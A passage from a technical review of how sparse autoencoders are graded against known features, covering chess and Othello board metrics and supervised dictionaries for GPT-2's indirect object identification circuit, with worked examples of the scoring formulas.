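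Mine/yours labels may still not match how the model represents the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, point out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and that a separate probe for each square ignores what the squares have in common. Their probe has one vector for each square, one for each colour and a shared rule for combining them. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that this kind of probe was almost as accurate as separate probes (99.2% against 99.4%) with 58% as many parameters. Treating facts such as "mine on F3" as unrelated may therefore miss structure that the model has.

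The chess model also represents the board relative to the player about to move. Karvonen and colleagues found a latent that fired for a knight on e2 when black was about to move and for a knight on e7 when white was. They interpret it as detecting an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. To avoid this complication, they graded chess SAEs only at points where white was about to move, so "mine" always meant white. For Othello, they used mine/yours labels.

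### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues described chess and Othello positions with a total of about 1,000 board state properties, which are yes-or-no facts that a program can compute for any position. Chess has 768 properties for pieces on squares (12 kinds of piece times 64 squares), such as "there is a white knight on f3", and about 140 for rules and strategy, such as whether the player to move is in check. Othello has 128 properties, one for each player's disc on each of the 64 squares.

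They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer, then graded them in two ways. Coverage measures whether single latents match single properties. A latent counts as on if its value exceeds a fraction $t$ of the largest value it ever takes:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t \, f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For each property $g$ in the list $G$, the researchers find the latent with the highest F1 and then average these scores:

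$$\text{Coverage} = \max_t \, \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i \, F_1(\phi_{i,t}, g)$$

They tried thresholds from 0 to 0.9, and the best was usually 0.2 or less. Their printed formula allows a different threshold for each property, but their description and Cao and colleagues' formula use one threshold for all properties, as here.

Board reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered from all the latents together. On 1,000 games, the researchers record every property that each latent predicts with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they mark a property as present whenever at least one of its recorded latents fires. They then compute the F1 score of the reconstructed board against the real one for each position and average the scores. Empty squares do not count, so leaving the board blank cannot improve an SAE's score.

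Suppose white has a knight on f3 in 400 of 1,000 positions, and an SAE has four latents that respond to this knight. Each latent fires in a different 100 of the 400 positions, when the knight appears with a particular arrangement of pawns. For example, one detects "white knight on f3 and white pawn on e4".

- Each latent has a precision of 1 for the knight and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Coverage uses only the best latent, so the knight contributes 0.4.
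- All four latents pass the 95% precision test, and one of them fires whenever the knight is there. Reconstruction therefore finds the knight in all 400 positions, with an F1 of 1. The first latent also helps to place the pawn on e4.

Conversely, a latent that fires on every occurrence of a property but is correct in only 90% of its firings has an F1 of 0.95. That is excellent for coverage, but the latent is useless for reconstruction because it fails the precision test.

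### How the SAEs scored

The table gives the best scores for pieces on squares. As a control, Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on models with the same architecture but random weights.

| Score | SAE, random-weight model | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
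| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs recovered most of the board without labels, and the control shows that this depended on what the models had learned. High reconstruction with much lower coverage suggests that many latents represent configurations of pieces, as in the example, and Karvonen and colleagues report finding many such latents. The size of the effect in chess is less certain because the paper's appendix gives lower scores for the best chess SAE, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining the difference.

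The Othello coverage scores also need a correction. Cao and colleagues noticed that the grading code leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192, three per square. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.67. If the published scores have this ceiling, the trained model's 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 of 0.78 over the 128 graded properties, and the random model's 0.27 to about 0.41. The linear probes scored 0.99, so they evidently had no such ceiling, and the table exaggerates their lead in Othello.

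The average F1 of 0.41 for a model with random weights is about what a latent that is always on would score. Such a latent would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency. Each player owns a given square about 27% of the time, so its F1 would be $2 \times 0.27 / 1.27 \approx 0.42$. So the control's coverage isn't evidence that a random network tracks the board.

The results for chess rules and strategy vary greatly. En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn has advanced two squares. A piece is pinned if moving it would expose its own king to capture.

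| Property | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction, trained model | SAE reconstruction, random-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| En passant is available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The SAE scores are misleading without the other columns. The 0.97 for having a queen is weak evidence of success, because an SAE trained on a random network scores almost as high. Queens tend to leave the board as the game goes on, so the move number alone predicts this feature well. The 0.92 for en passant is much stronger evidence, since the random network scores zero. It is unclear whether pins count as a failure of the SAE, because even a probe trained on labels reaches only 0.67 and the model may not represent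 pins linearly at all. The ability to give check is a clearer failure. A probe detects it with an F1 of 0.93, so the information is available, but reconstruction from the SAE scores only 0.27.

Starting positions can inflate the scores in the same way as queens. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still where they began, so anyone who knows the move number can guess much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore did not score pieces on their starting squares. An SAE on the model's first layer, which has very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01 with the starting squares excluded and 0.52 with them included. Excluding them lowered the linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

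### What L0 and loss recovered did not show

Researchers usually compare SAEs by L0 and loss recovered. Loss recovered measures how well a model still predicts after the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. If $H$ is the model's prediction loss, then

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{zero}}}{H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $H_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. A score of 1 means that the replacement did no harm.

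Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents. The two widths looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered, but the wider SAEs had better coverage and reconstruction. Coverage is based on the best of all latents, so a wider SAE is more likely to find a good match by chance. Chance is less likely to explain the better reconstruction, because the researchers chose the latents on one set of games and tested them on another.

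The board scores also helped to assess a new training method, p-annealing. It modifies the L1 penalty by first raising each latent activation to a power $p$:

$$S(f) = \sum_i f_i^{\,p}$$

Training starts with $p = 1$, the ordinary L1 penalty, and later lowers $p$ steadily to 0.2. Suppose one latent at strength 2 and two latents at strength 1 each reconstruct an activation equally well. At $p = 1$, the penalty is 2 for both options. At $p = 0.2$, it is $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$ for the single latent and still 2 for the pair, so using fewer latents now gives a lower penalty. As $p$ approaches zero, the penalty approaches a count of the active latents.

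Training starts with a higher $p$ because starting with a low one would make it more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. The method also adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as $p$ falls so that the penalty does not change suddenly in strength.

Standard SAEs trained with p-annealing had consistently better coverage than those trained with L1, and better scores on the older metrics. The result could have gone the other way, because a low $p$ also lowers the penalty for merging features that fire together. Gated SAEs sometimes had a higher loss recovered but did not have better coverage, and they need 50% more computation per forward pass. Karvonen and colleagues describe p-annealing as comparable to Gated SAEs on coverage in one place, but report clear improvements under the board metrics in another. The evidence that p-annealing improves on L1 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it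 improves on Gated SAEs, and all of this evidence comes from board games.

The new metrics, coverage and board reconstruction, generally agreed with the old ones, L0 and loss recovered. Coverage and reconstruction were highest for SAEs with fairly low L0 and good loss recovered, which researchers already preferred. The new metrics were most useful for distinguishing between these SAEs.

### Whether the model thinks in squares

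The key assumes that facts about single squares are natural units for the model. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent local rules instead of one general procedure. In one rule they found, if a player has moved on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error.

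Lin and colleagues found similar rules for choosing moves. A move is legal if a line of opposing discs runs from the new disc to another of the player's own, and there are 1,036 such patterns on the board. They identified 610 neurons that each detected, with an F1 above 0.99, a group of patterns that make the same move legal. In three of the later layers, such neurons accounted for 75% of all the patterns. Switching them off changed the predicted probability of the matching move much more than that of other moves. The effect was about 1.5 percentage points in most layers and about 15 points in the last layer, where the neurons suppressed the move.

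The rules are consistent with the claim that the model represents the board, since probes can read the board and edits to it change the predictions, however the model computes it. But the rules make single squares a questionable answer key. A latent that fired exactly when G1 was a legal move would describe something the model needs, but it could earn almost no credit under either metric, because the Othello key has no property for legal moves and the latent might not reliably indicate who owns any particular square.

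Evidence for the rules is mixed. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the model also learned a single compact algorithm. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports a failed attempt to explain how the model computes which discs change colour. It treats the failure as mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out interpretable rules, but the attempt tested only one specific set of rules.

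The model may also rely less on the board state late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler clues may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet edits to the model's internal board state still worked late in the game, leaving only 0.11 errors, so the model was still using it.

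Some facts about the board matter little for the next move, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) argues that a model should represent these less well. Training directly rewards a feature only if it improves the current prediction. Other features still develop because they help with later moves or share computations with useful features, but training encourages them less. This could explain earlier findings that the model does not reliably distinguish boards with the same legal moves. An SAE that missed such features might still be an accurate description of the model.

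An Othello-GPT trained on random games is a safer choice for grading SAEs than one trained on championship games. Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and others showing that the championship version sometimes accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. The random-game version does not have this fault.

Sparsity may itself push SAEs towards representing configurations of squares. Every Othello position has exactly 64 true facts of the form "this square is mine, yours or empty", and an average position has about 34 discs. If the model had a separate feature for each fact, an SAE would need dozens of active latents to represent them separately. An SAE with a lower L0 would have to combine squares, much as the SAEs in the toy models mixed features when L0 was too low. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic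 Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found that Othello dictionaries are dense. In a model with 128-dimensional activations, L0 sometimes approached 128, compared with the 10 to 20 that the paper cites as typical for a 512-dimensional layer of a language model.

For these reasons, nobody knows what coverage a perfect SAE would have, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. If the model's features are configurations, the ideal score is below 1, and an SAE could raise its coverage by describing the model less faithfully. Reconstruction depends less on the choice of ground-truth features, but it also depends on the rule for reading the board from the latents. Karvonen and colleagues warn that other rules may give qualitatively different results.

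### Later tests on Othello

Karvonen and colleagues start from the ground-truth board features and search for matching latents, so a latent that matches nothing does not lower the score. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, starts from the latents and measures how well the board features explain each one. Zhang uses a six-layer model that plays on a 6×6 board. As in the earlier results, linear probes on the model are more accurate for mine/yours (98.0%) than for black/white (75.5%).

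Zhang's key has about 700 yes-or-no features. They include the contents of each square, recent moves, the discs that have just changed colour and the directions in which they lie. For each latent, Zhang trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about these features, to predict when the latent fires. The share of SAE latents that a tree could predict with an F1 above 0.99 fell steadily through the network:

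| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with F1 above 0.99 | 35.8% | 28.2% | 20.7% | 15.4% | 10.2% | 6.8% |

Many of the clearest latents had very simple meanings. One fired as long as square 16 was empty. It would earn no credit under Karvonen and colleagues' metrics, which do not score empty squares.

About 20% of the SAE latents still had an F1 of 0.9 or less when Zhang replaced the single tree with a random forest, which combines many trees. Zhang concludes that the key lacks the right concepts for these latents, and rules out the SAEs as the cause because the model's legal-move accuracy falls only from 99.62% to between 99.3% and 99.6% when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. But good performance does not guarantee correct latents, since SAEs in the toy models reconstructed activations perfectly while absorbing one feature into another. Some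 of the unexplained latents may represent concepts missing from the key, and others may be mixtures that the model does not use as units.

Zhang also tested whether the model uses the latents that the key does explain. In one experiment, Zhang switched off ten latents for an opposing disc on a certain square. The total probability the model gave to moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20% to 34%. Switching off an unrelated latent left it at about 20%. All six experiments used positions from a single game, so they show that some latents have the expected effect but not how many do.

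*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a different study of the 8×8 model, also found that early layers represent fixed properties such as the edges of the board, while deeper layers track the discs as they change. An SAE's grade therefore depends on the layer as well as on the ground-truth features used for grading.

Cao and colleagues applied Karvonen and colleagues' metrics to eight SAE designs with 8,192 latents each. They chose SAEs with an L0 close to 219 to keep differences in sparsity from dominating the comparison. Board reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, which confirms that SAEs with similar sparsity can differ greatly in how much of the board they reveal. However, the SAEs also differed in their training inputs. Five came from Karvonen and colleagues' collection and were trained on raw activations, while the other three were trained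 on rescaled ones.

They also tried the SAEs on a practical task, detecting illegal moves without labels. Their detector measures how far the activation moves from one turn to the next and treats an unusually short step as a sign of an illegal move. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time with the model's own activations and about 75% of the time with the latents of a Gated SAE, the best of the eight. A linear probe trained on labelled moves scored 94% on its own test set, so the activations contained most of the information about legality, but the unsupervised detector did not extract it.

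## Supervised feature dictionaries for indirect object identification

The ground-truth features for chess and Othello come from the rules of the game, so the models may not use the same ones. Ground truth can also come from the steps a model uses to solve a task. In indirect object identification (IOI), a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues labelled each prompt with the variables in GPT-2 Small's known circuit for this task, then used the labels to build a feature dictionary to compare with an SAE's.

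### The task and the circuit

The name that appears twice ("John") is the subject (S), and the other name ("Mary") is the indirect object (IO). The third attribute, Pos, is the order in which the names first appear. Its value is ABB when the IO comes first, as in the example, and BAB when the S comes first, as in a sentence that begins "When John and Mary".

Makelov and colleagues generated prompts from three sentence templates and 216 names. GPT-2 Small predicted the right name for about 91% of the test prompts. They also used a finer measure, the logit difference, defined as the log-probability of the IO name minus that of the S name. It averaged about 3.3, so the model typically gave the IO name about 27 times the probability of the S name.

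In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. An attention head copies information from one token to another. It compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the better the two match, the more it copies of that token's value. In simplified form, the circuit works like this:

1. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
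2. S-inhibition heads pass on which name was repeated and where it first appeared.
3. Name mover heads use this signal to attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the name and position signals separately by replacing the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered prompts. The table gives the resulting logit differences:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
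|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| S and IO exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9 in every row, enough to give the wrong name the higher logit. Changing the name signal had a smaller effect. The two effects are roughly additive, which supports treating S and Pos as separate parts of the same activation.

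### A dictionary made from averages

Makelov and colleagues built a separate dictionary for each location in the circuit, such as the output of one head. They recorded activations on 20,000 prompts. The vector for an attribute value is the average activation on prompts with that value, minus the overall average:

$$u_{\text{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = x] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

They computed the vectors for S and Pos in the same way and called the result a mean feature dictionary. To reconstruct an activation, they add the three vectors that apply to the prompt:

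$$\hat{a} = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

A dictionary has one vector for each of 216 names in each of two roles and one for each of the two possible name orders, 434 in total. A head's activations have 64 dimensions, so the vectors are in superposition. The vectors have a fixed strength, unlike SAE latents, because a name such as "Mary" either is the indirect object or is not.

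Simple averages work here because the attributes vary almost independently. If "Mary" were usually paired with "John", the average for IO = Mary would also contain part of John's vector. For attributes that depend on each other, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares, as Venhoff and colleagues later did. Averaging also has a safeguard, since the vectors for any attribute that a linear probe cannot predict from the activations shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows.

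An edit subtracts one vector and adds another. The following numbers are made up to illustrate this:

| Prompts | Average activation | Attribute vector |
|---|---|---|
| All | (2, 1, 0) | |
| IO = Mary | (4, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| IO = Anna | (1, 3, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) |
| S = John | (2, 0, 2) | (0, −1, 2) |
| Pos = ABB | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

For the prompt about Mary and John, the reconstruction is $(2,1,0) + (2,0,1) + (0,-1,2) + (1,0,0) = (5,0,3)$. Suppose the actual activation is $(5.2, 0.1, 2.9)$. To change Mary to Anna, we compute

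$$(5.2,\, 0.1,\, 2.9) - (2,\, 0,\, 1) + (-1,\, 2,\, 0) = (2.2,\, 2.1,\, 1.9)$$

This is close to $(2, 2, 2)$, the dictionary's reconstruction for a prompt about Anna and John. The edit keeps the vectors for John and ABB, as well as the error of $(0.2, 0.1, -0.1)$, which is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Makelov and colleagues applied three tests to the supervised dictionary and then to SAEs. They intervened on groups of heads that share a role, because this has a stronger effect than changing one head.

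The sufficiency test replaces the activations with their reconstructions. If $D$ is the average logit difference, the score is

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{D_{\text{reconstruction}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

The necessity test removes everything that the dictionary captured and keeps only its error, so each activation becomes $\mathbb{E}[a] + (a - \hat{a})$. If the dictionary captured everything relevant, this should do as much damage as replacing the activation with the overall average:

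$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|D_{\text{error}} - D_{\text{average}}|}{|D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{average}}|}$$

For example, suppose the logit difference is 3.3 originally, 3.0 with reconstructions, 0.5 with averages and 0.9 with the error alone. Sufficiency is then 0.91 and necessity is $1 - 0.4/2.8 = 0.86$.

The necessity test helps because a useless dictionary can still score above zero on sufficiency. A dictionary that reconstructed every activation as the overall average would have a sufficiency of 0.15 in this example, and more at locations where the rest of the model can compensate. Its necessity would be zero, because its error would contain all the information about the prompt.

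Neither score uses the three attributes, so a poor result counts against an SAE regardless of which labels are right. But an SAE with one latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos could have excellent scores on both, so a good result does not show that a dictionary separates the attributes.

### Editing without matching latents to labels

To test control, Makelov and colleagues edit one attribute and compare the result with a reference intervention. For a change from Mary to Anna, they take the activation from the same sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary" and insert it into the original run as the reference. Edit accuracy is the share of prompts on which the edit and the reference lead to the same next-token prediction.

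In the May 2024 preprint, the supervised dictionary's edits agreed with the reference more than 80% of the time for IO and Pos. S was a poor test of editing because changing the subject from John to Tom leaves "Mary" as the right answer, so the unedited model often agrees with the reference too.

SAE latents have no labels, and an SAE may divide the same information differently from the supervised dictionary. For example, it might represent a name with one latent for the name's usual gender and another that adds a small correction for the individual name. The correction latent could have a low cosine similarity with the supervised vector for that name, even though the two latents together point in the same direction as that vector.

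Latents could also represent overlapping pairs of names. One latent might fire for Mary and Anna, and another for Mary and Jane, so that the two together identify Mary. If the names are equally common, each latent has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of only 0.67 for "Mary". Makelov and colleagues found that their SAEs' latents resembled overlapping groups of names more than any other arrangement they described.

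The editing test therefore does not require any particular latent to mean "Mary". Let $a_s$ be the original activation and $a_t$ the target activation from the changed prompt. The researchers choose a set $R$ of latents to remove from the original and a set $A$ to add from the target, with at most $k$ latents in total:

$$\min_{R,\,A} \; \Big\lVert a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i w_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i w_i - a_t \Big\rVert$$

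Here $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are its activations on the original and changed prompts. Finding the best sets exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they use a greedy search that repeatedly makes the single change that helps most. With $k = 2$, an edit can remove one latent and add one, like a supervised edit.

An SAE with a latent for every full combination would pass this test too. With 216 names, there are $216 \times 215 \times 2 = 92{,}880$ combinations. Exchanging the latent for "Mary, John, ABB" for the one for "Anna, John, ABB" would give the right prediction, but only by overwriting the whole activation. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues measure edit magnitude, the total weight of the removed latents. The weight of latent $i$ is its share of the reconstruction:

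$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{(f_i w_i) \cdot (\hat{a} - b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert \hat{a} - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2}$$

The weights of all active latents add up to 1. In the made-up example, the reconstruction minus the overall average is $(3, -1, 3)$. Mary's vector has a weight of $9/19 \approx 0.47$, John's has 0.37 and the position vector has 0.16. The supervised edit removes a weight of 0.47, while removing the combination latent would remove the full weight of 1.

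The greedy search still gives SAEs an advantage that the supervised dictionary lacks, because it selects latents separately for each prompt using the target activation, whereas the supervised edit from Mary to Anna always uses the same two vectors. Makelov and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter "interpretation-aware" version. It ranks the active latents by their F1 scores for "Mary" or "Anna", then removes the top $k/2$ for the old name and adds the top $k/2$ for the new one. This is closer to how someone would use an SAE in practice, because they would have to know what a latent means before choosing it.

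### Interpreting the latents

For the third test, Makelov and colleagues looked for the description that best predicted when each latent fired, as measured by F1. They considered single attribute values, combinations such as "IO is Mary and comes first", a name's usual gender, and groups of up to 10 names, or up to 30 for SAEs trained on web text. The supervised vectors have a perfect F1 by definition.

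Many SAE latents had an F1 above 0.8, so their precision and recall were both at least 0.67. SAEs trained on general text had between 25 and 1,176 latents with a good description at each of 27 locations. But allowing groups of names makes high scores easier to reach. A latent that fired for ten unrelated names could have an F1 of 1, even though nobody would recognise the group as a concept.

One latent fired for 23 IO names, with an F1 of 0.86. Many of the names began with E, such as Elijah and Emily, but the group also included Andrew, Dave and Keith. On ordinary web text, the latent fired just before words beginning with E and raised the model's probability of predicting them. "Begins with E" therefore describes the latent better than a list of names does, though not perfectly.

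Makelov and colleagues also checked whether the latents with good descriptions affected the model's answers. In the SAEs trained on IOI prompts, keeping only latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it.

### Results for SAEs

The researchers trained task SAEs only on activations from IOI prompts, and full-distribution SAEs on activations from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The L1 task SAEs had 1,024 latents, and usually fewer than 25 were active at once. The full-distribution SAEs had 8,192 latents and were trained on 250 million activations.

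| SAE | Training data | Editing compared with the supervised dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | IOI prompts | markedly worse |
| Gated | IOI prompts | competitive |
| TopK, 3 active latents | IOI prompts | competitive, and generally the best SAE |
| L1 | web text | worse still, and often needed 32 or more changed latents |
| L1, frozen random decoder | IOI prompts | much worse than the trained L1 SAE |

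L1 task SAEs did well on sufficiency and necessity, so poor reconstruction alone does not explain their difficulty with editing. Changing four or six latents instead of two improved their edits only slightly. Full-distribution SAEs did poorly on all these measures. Their edits sometimes failed even when 32 latents were changed, and sometimes removed almost the entire reconstruction.

The frozen decoder tests whether a search through many random directions would do just as well. Its directions kept their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trained. The trained L1 task SAEs did much better than this control, so their learned directions were useful. The preprint also reports that the control did about as well as the full-distribution SAEs, so on this test, directions learned from web text had no clear advantage over random directions with an encoder trained on the task. The main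 text of the conference version includes only the first comparison.

The poor result for SAEs trained on web text may not apply to newer SAEs. Only a small part of the web text resembles IOI prompts, and between 20% and 90% of the latents in these SAEs were dead. Makelov and colleagues did not train Gated or TopK SAEs on web text for this task. On a different task and a smaller model, they tried TopK SAEs trained on general text, but these could not match the supervised edits even with eight latents changed.

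### From "fall short" to "competitive"

Assessments of SAEs became more favourable over about a year. An early workshop version reported both successes and failures. The May 2024 preprint concluded that both task and full-distribution SAEs fell short of supervised dictionaries, but it tested only L1 SAEs. Later that year, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) compared L1, Gated and TopK SAEs more systematically. Its abstract describes SAE features as on par with supervised ones, but also says more cautiously that TopK SAEs "can almost match" them. The version of the May preprint published at ICLR in 2025 calls Gated and especially TopK SAEs competitive.

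The assessment of reconstruction also changed. The preprint describes the L1 task SAEs' approximation as significantly worse than the supervised dictionary's, though not catastrophically bad, while the conference version calls the same kind of SAE good at sufficiency and necessity.

Part of the improvement came from better training and selection. The original researchers chose L1 SAEs by balancing sparsity against reconstruction. Makelov instead chose the penalty and training checkpoint that produced edits closest to the target activations, which is nearly the same as choosing by the test score. This is a fair way to find out what SAEs can achieve, but it requires pairs of prompts that differ in one known attribute.

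The design of the SAE probably mattered too. L1 and Gated SAEs had the same training schedule and range of penalties, and at the highest penalty only three or four latents were active. Edits made with the L1 SAEs were still markedly worse. One possible reason is that the L1 penalty shrinks latent activations, so removing a latent leaves part of its feature behind. Gated SAEs are designed to avoid this shrinkage.

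TopK's advantage is harder to attribute to its design, because its number of active latents was chosen using the ground truth. Makelov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 3, 6, 12 and 24 active latents, but used 3 in the editing comparison to match the supervised dictionary's three active vectors. Having fewer active latents also helps because each has more weight on average. The weights add up to 1, so they average 0.33 when three latents are active and only 0.04 when 24 are. If an edit can exchange only one latent for another, it can change much more of the activation in the sparser SAE, whatever the latents represent.

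Two missing comparisons would help separate these explanations. Results for TopK SAEs with 6, 12 or 24 active latents would show how much the match with the key mattered. A frozen-decoder TopK SAE with three active latents would show how well extreme sparsity can do with random directions. Three may also not be the right number at every location. Many locations represent S and Pos together, but Makelov and colleagues name only one that represents all three attributes.

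An SAE can learn latents for individual names without such a close match. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes an SAE trained on 2,000 IOI prompts with 16 names. The SAE had about 87 active latents per input, but some latents still responded selectively to particular IO names. Editing a name precisely by exchanging two latents is harder than finding a latent that responds to it.

The training data also matched the ground-truth attributes. Prompts generated from a few templates differ mainly in their names, name order, places and objects, so the three attributes presumably account for much of what a task SAE has to explain. A researcher who doesn't know a model's features cannot prepare data this way or set the number of active latents to match them.

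*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark with several tasks, reported less favorable results for SAEs. A supervised method for finding directions did best, and SAE latents were generally no better than individual neurons as units for interventions.

### Occlusion

Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE can learn one attribute well but barely learn another in the same activation. They call this occlusion. It occurred in the queries of one name mover head, which represent both IO and S. Removing either attribute there changed the logit difference by about 0.5, so both affect the model's output.

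The researchers trained SAEs of several widths on 100,000 prompts, more than the number of possible combinations of the attributes. The table shows the share of names for which some latent had an F1 of at least 0.5, at the penalty that worked best:

| Width | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IO names | 81% | 82% | 84% | 85% |
| S names | 5% | 5% | 9% | 10% |

Even the widest SAE found few S names, although it had almost 19 times as many latents as the supervised dictionary had vectors. The IO vectors in that dictionary were slightly longer than the S vectors, so the researchers suspected that SAEs favour larger features. To test this, they subtracted a growing fraction of the IO vectors from the activations before training. As the IO vectors shrank, the SAEs found fewer IO names and more S names.

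A penalty can exaggerate a small difference in size. If a feature of strength $s$ has a latent to itself, the loss $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. Compared with leaving the feature out, the latent then saves

$$\left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

For example, strengths of 2.5 and 2.2 give savings of 6.25 and 4.84 without a penalty, a ratio of 1.3. With $\lambda = 4$, the savings are 0.25 and 0.04, a ratio of more than 6.

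This cannot be the whole explanation, because lower penalties did not help. At the lowest penalty, the SAEs found no S names and fewer IO names. Makelov and colleagues reproduced occlusion in a toy model that added random vectors of the two sizes, but the effect weakened and then disappeared as they lowered the F1 threshold from 0.9. In GPT-2 Small, occlusion was still strong at a threshold of 0.5. Size evidently contributes, but something else in the real activations may make S names harder to find.

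### Over-splitting

At the same head, the SAEs also showed what Makelov and colleagues call over-splitting. They often used ten or more latents for Pos, which has only two values. Each latent fired on a small, mostly separate group of prompts with the same Pos value, and the groups had no clear meaning.

Splitting a feature across several latents sharply reduces F1. If ten latents each cover a separate tenth of the ABB prompts, every latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, for an F1 of 0.18. Splitting has less effect on the greedy editing test, because the test can use whichever latent is active on each prompt.

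Overfitting is not the only cause, because SAEs trained with different random seeds or on different data found Pos latents that were more alike than chance would explain. The researchers then built a toy model with two clusters of points in 100 dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with $\lVert \mu \rVert = 2$ and random noise of variance 1 in every dimension. An ideal SAE for this toy model would seem to need only two latents, one for each cluster.

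But two latents leave most of the data unexplained. The average squared length of a point is $4 + 100 = 104$, and only $4 + 1 = 5$ of this lies along the line between the centres. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by using more latents to reconstruct the noise. Makelov and colleagues constructed SAEs with 1,000 randomly chosen latents and found that these had a lower loss than the ideal pair at every penalty they compared. SAEs trained with many latents also split the clusters, so more training data would not solve the problem.

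Makelov and colleagues caution that over-splitting does not necessarily mean an SAE has failed, because a two-valued attribute may not be part of the best sparse description of the activations. The small groups might reflect real variation that the ground-truth labels do not capture, though nobody has found a clear meaning for them.

### Whether the attributes decide the grade

Researchers chose the attributes IO, S and Pos, so an SAE could get a low grade for describing the model in other terms. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this as a central limitation, but they argue that the choice is not arbitrary, because the supervised dictionary must itself pass the causal tests before anyone uses it to grade an SAE.

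The tests can reject a plausible set of ground-truth features. Makelov and colleagues tried labelling each prompt by its first, second and third name. These labels contain all the information in IO, S and Pos, but the resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly. A sum of separate vectors for the three names cannot represent whether the third name repeats the first or the second, which the circuit depends on.

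Further support comes from the attention scores, which determine how strongly a head attends to each token. Makelov and colleagues split the queries and keys of a name mover head into their attribute vectors and calculated how much each pair contributed to the score. Of the nine pairings, only S with S, Pos with Pos and IO with IO had significant effects. The first two were expected from the known circuit. The IO pairing was a surprise because it reduced attention to the correct name, leaving the head to rely on position to tell the names apart.

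But passing the tests does not make a key unique. Makelov and colleagues also tried a key with two combined attributes, (IO, Pos) and (S, Pos). It gave nearly the same reconstructions, because each combined vector can include half of the position vector:

$$u_{\text{IO}=x,\,\text{ABB}} = u_{\text{IO}=x} + \tfrac{1}{2}u_{\text{ABB}}, \qquad u_{\text{S}=y,\,\text{ABB}} = u_{\text{S}=y} + \tfrac{1}{2}u_{\text{ABB}}$$

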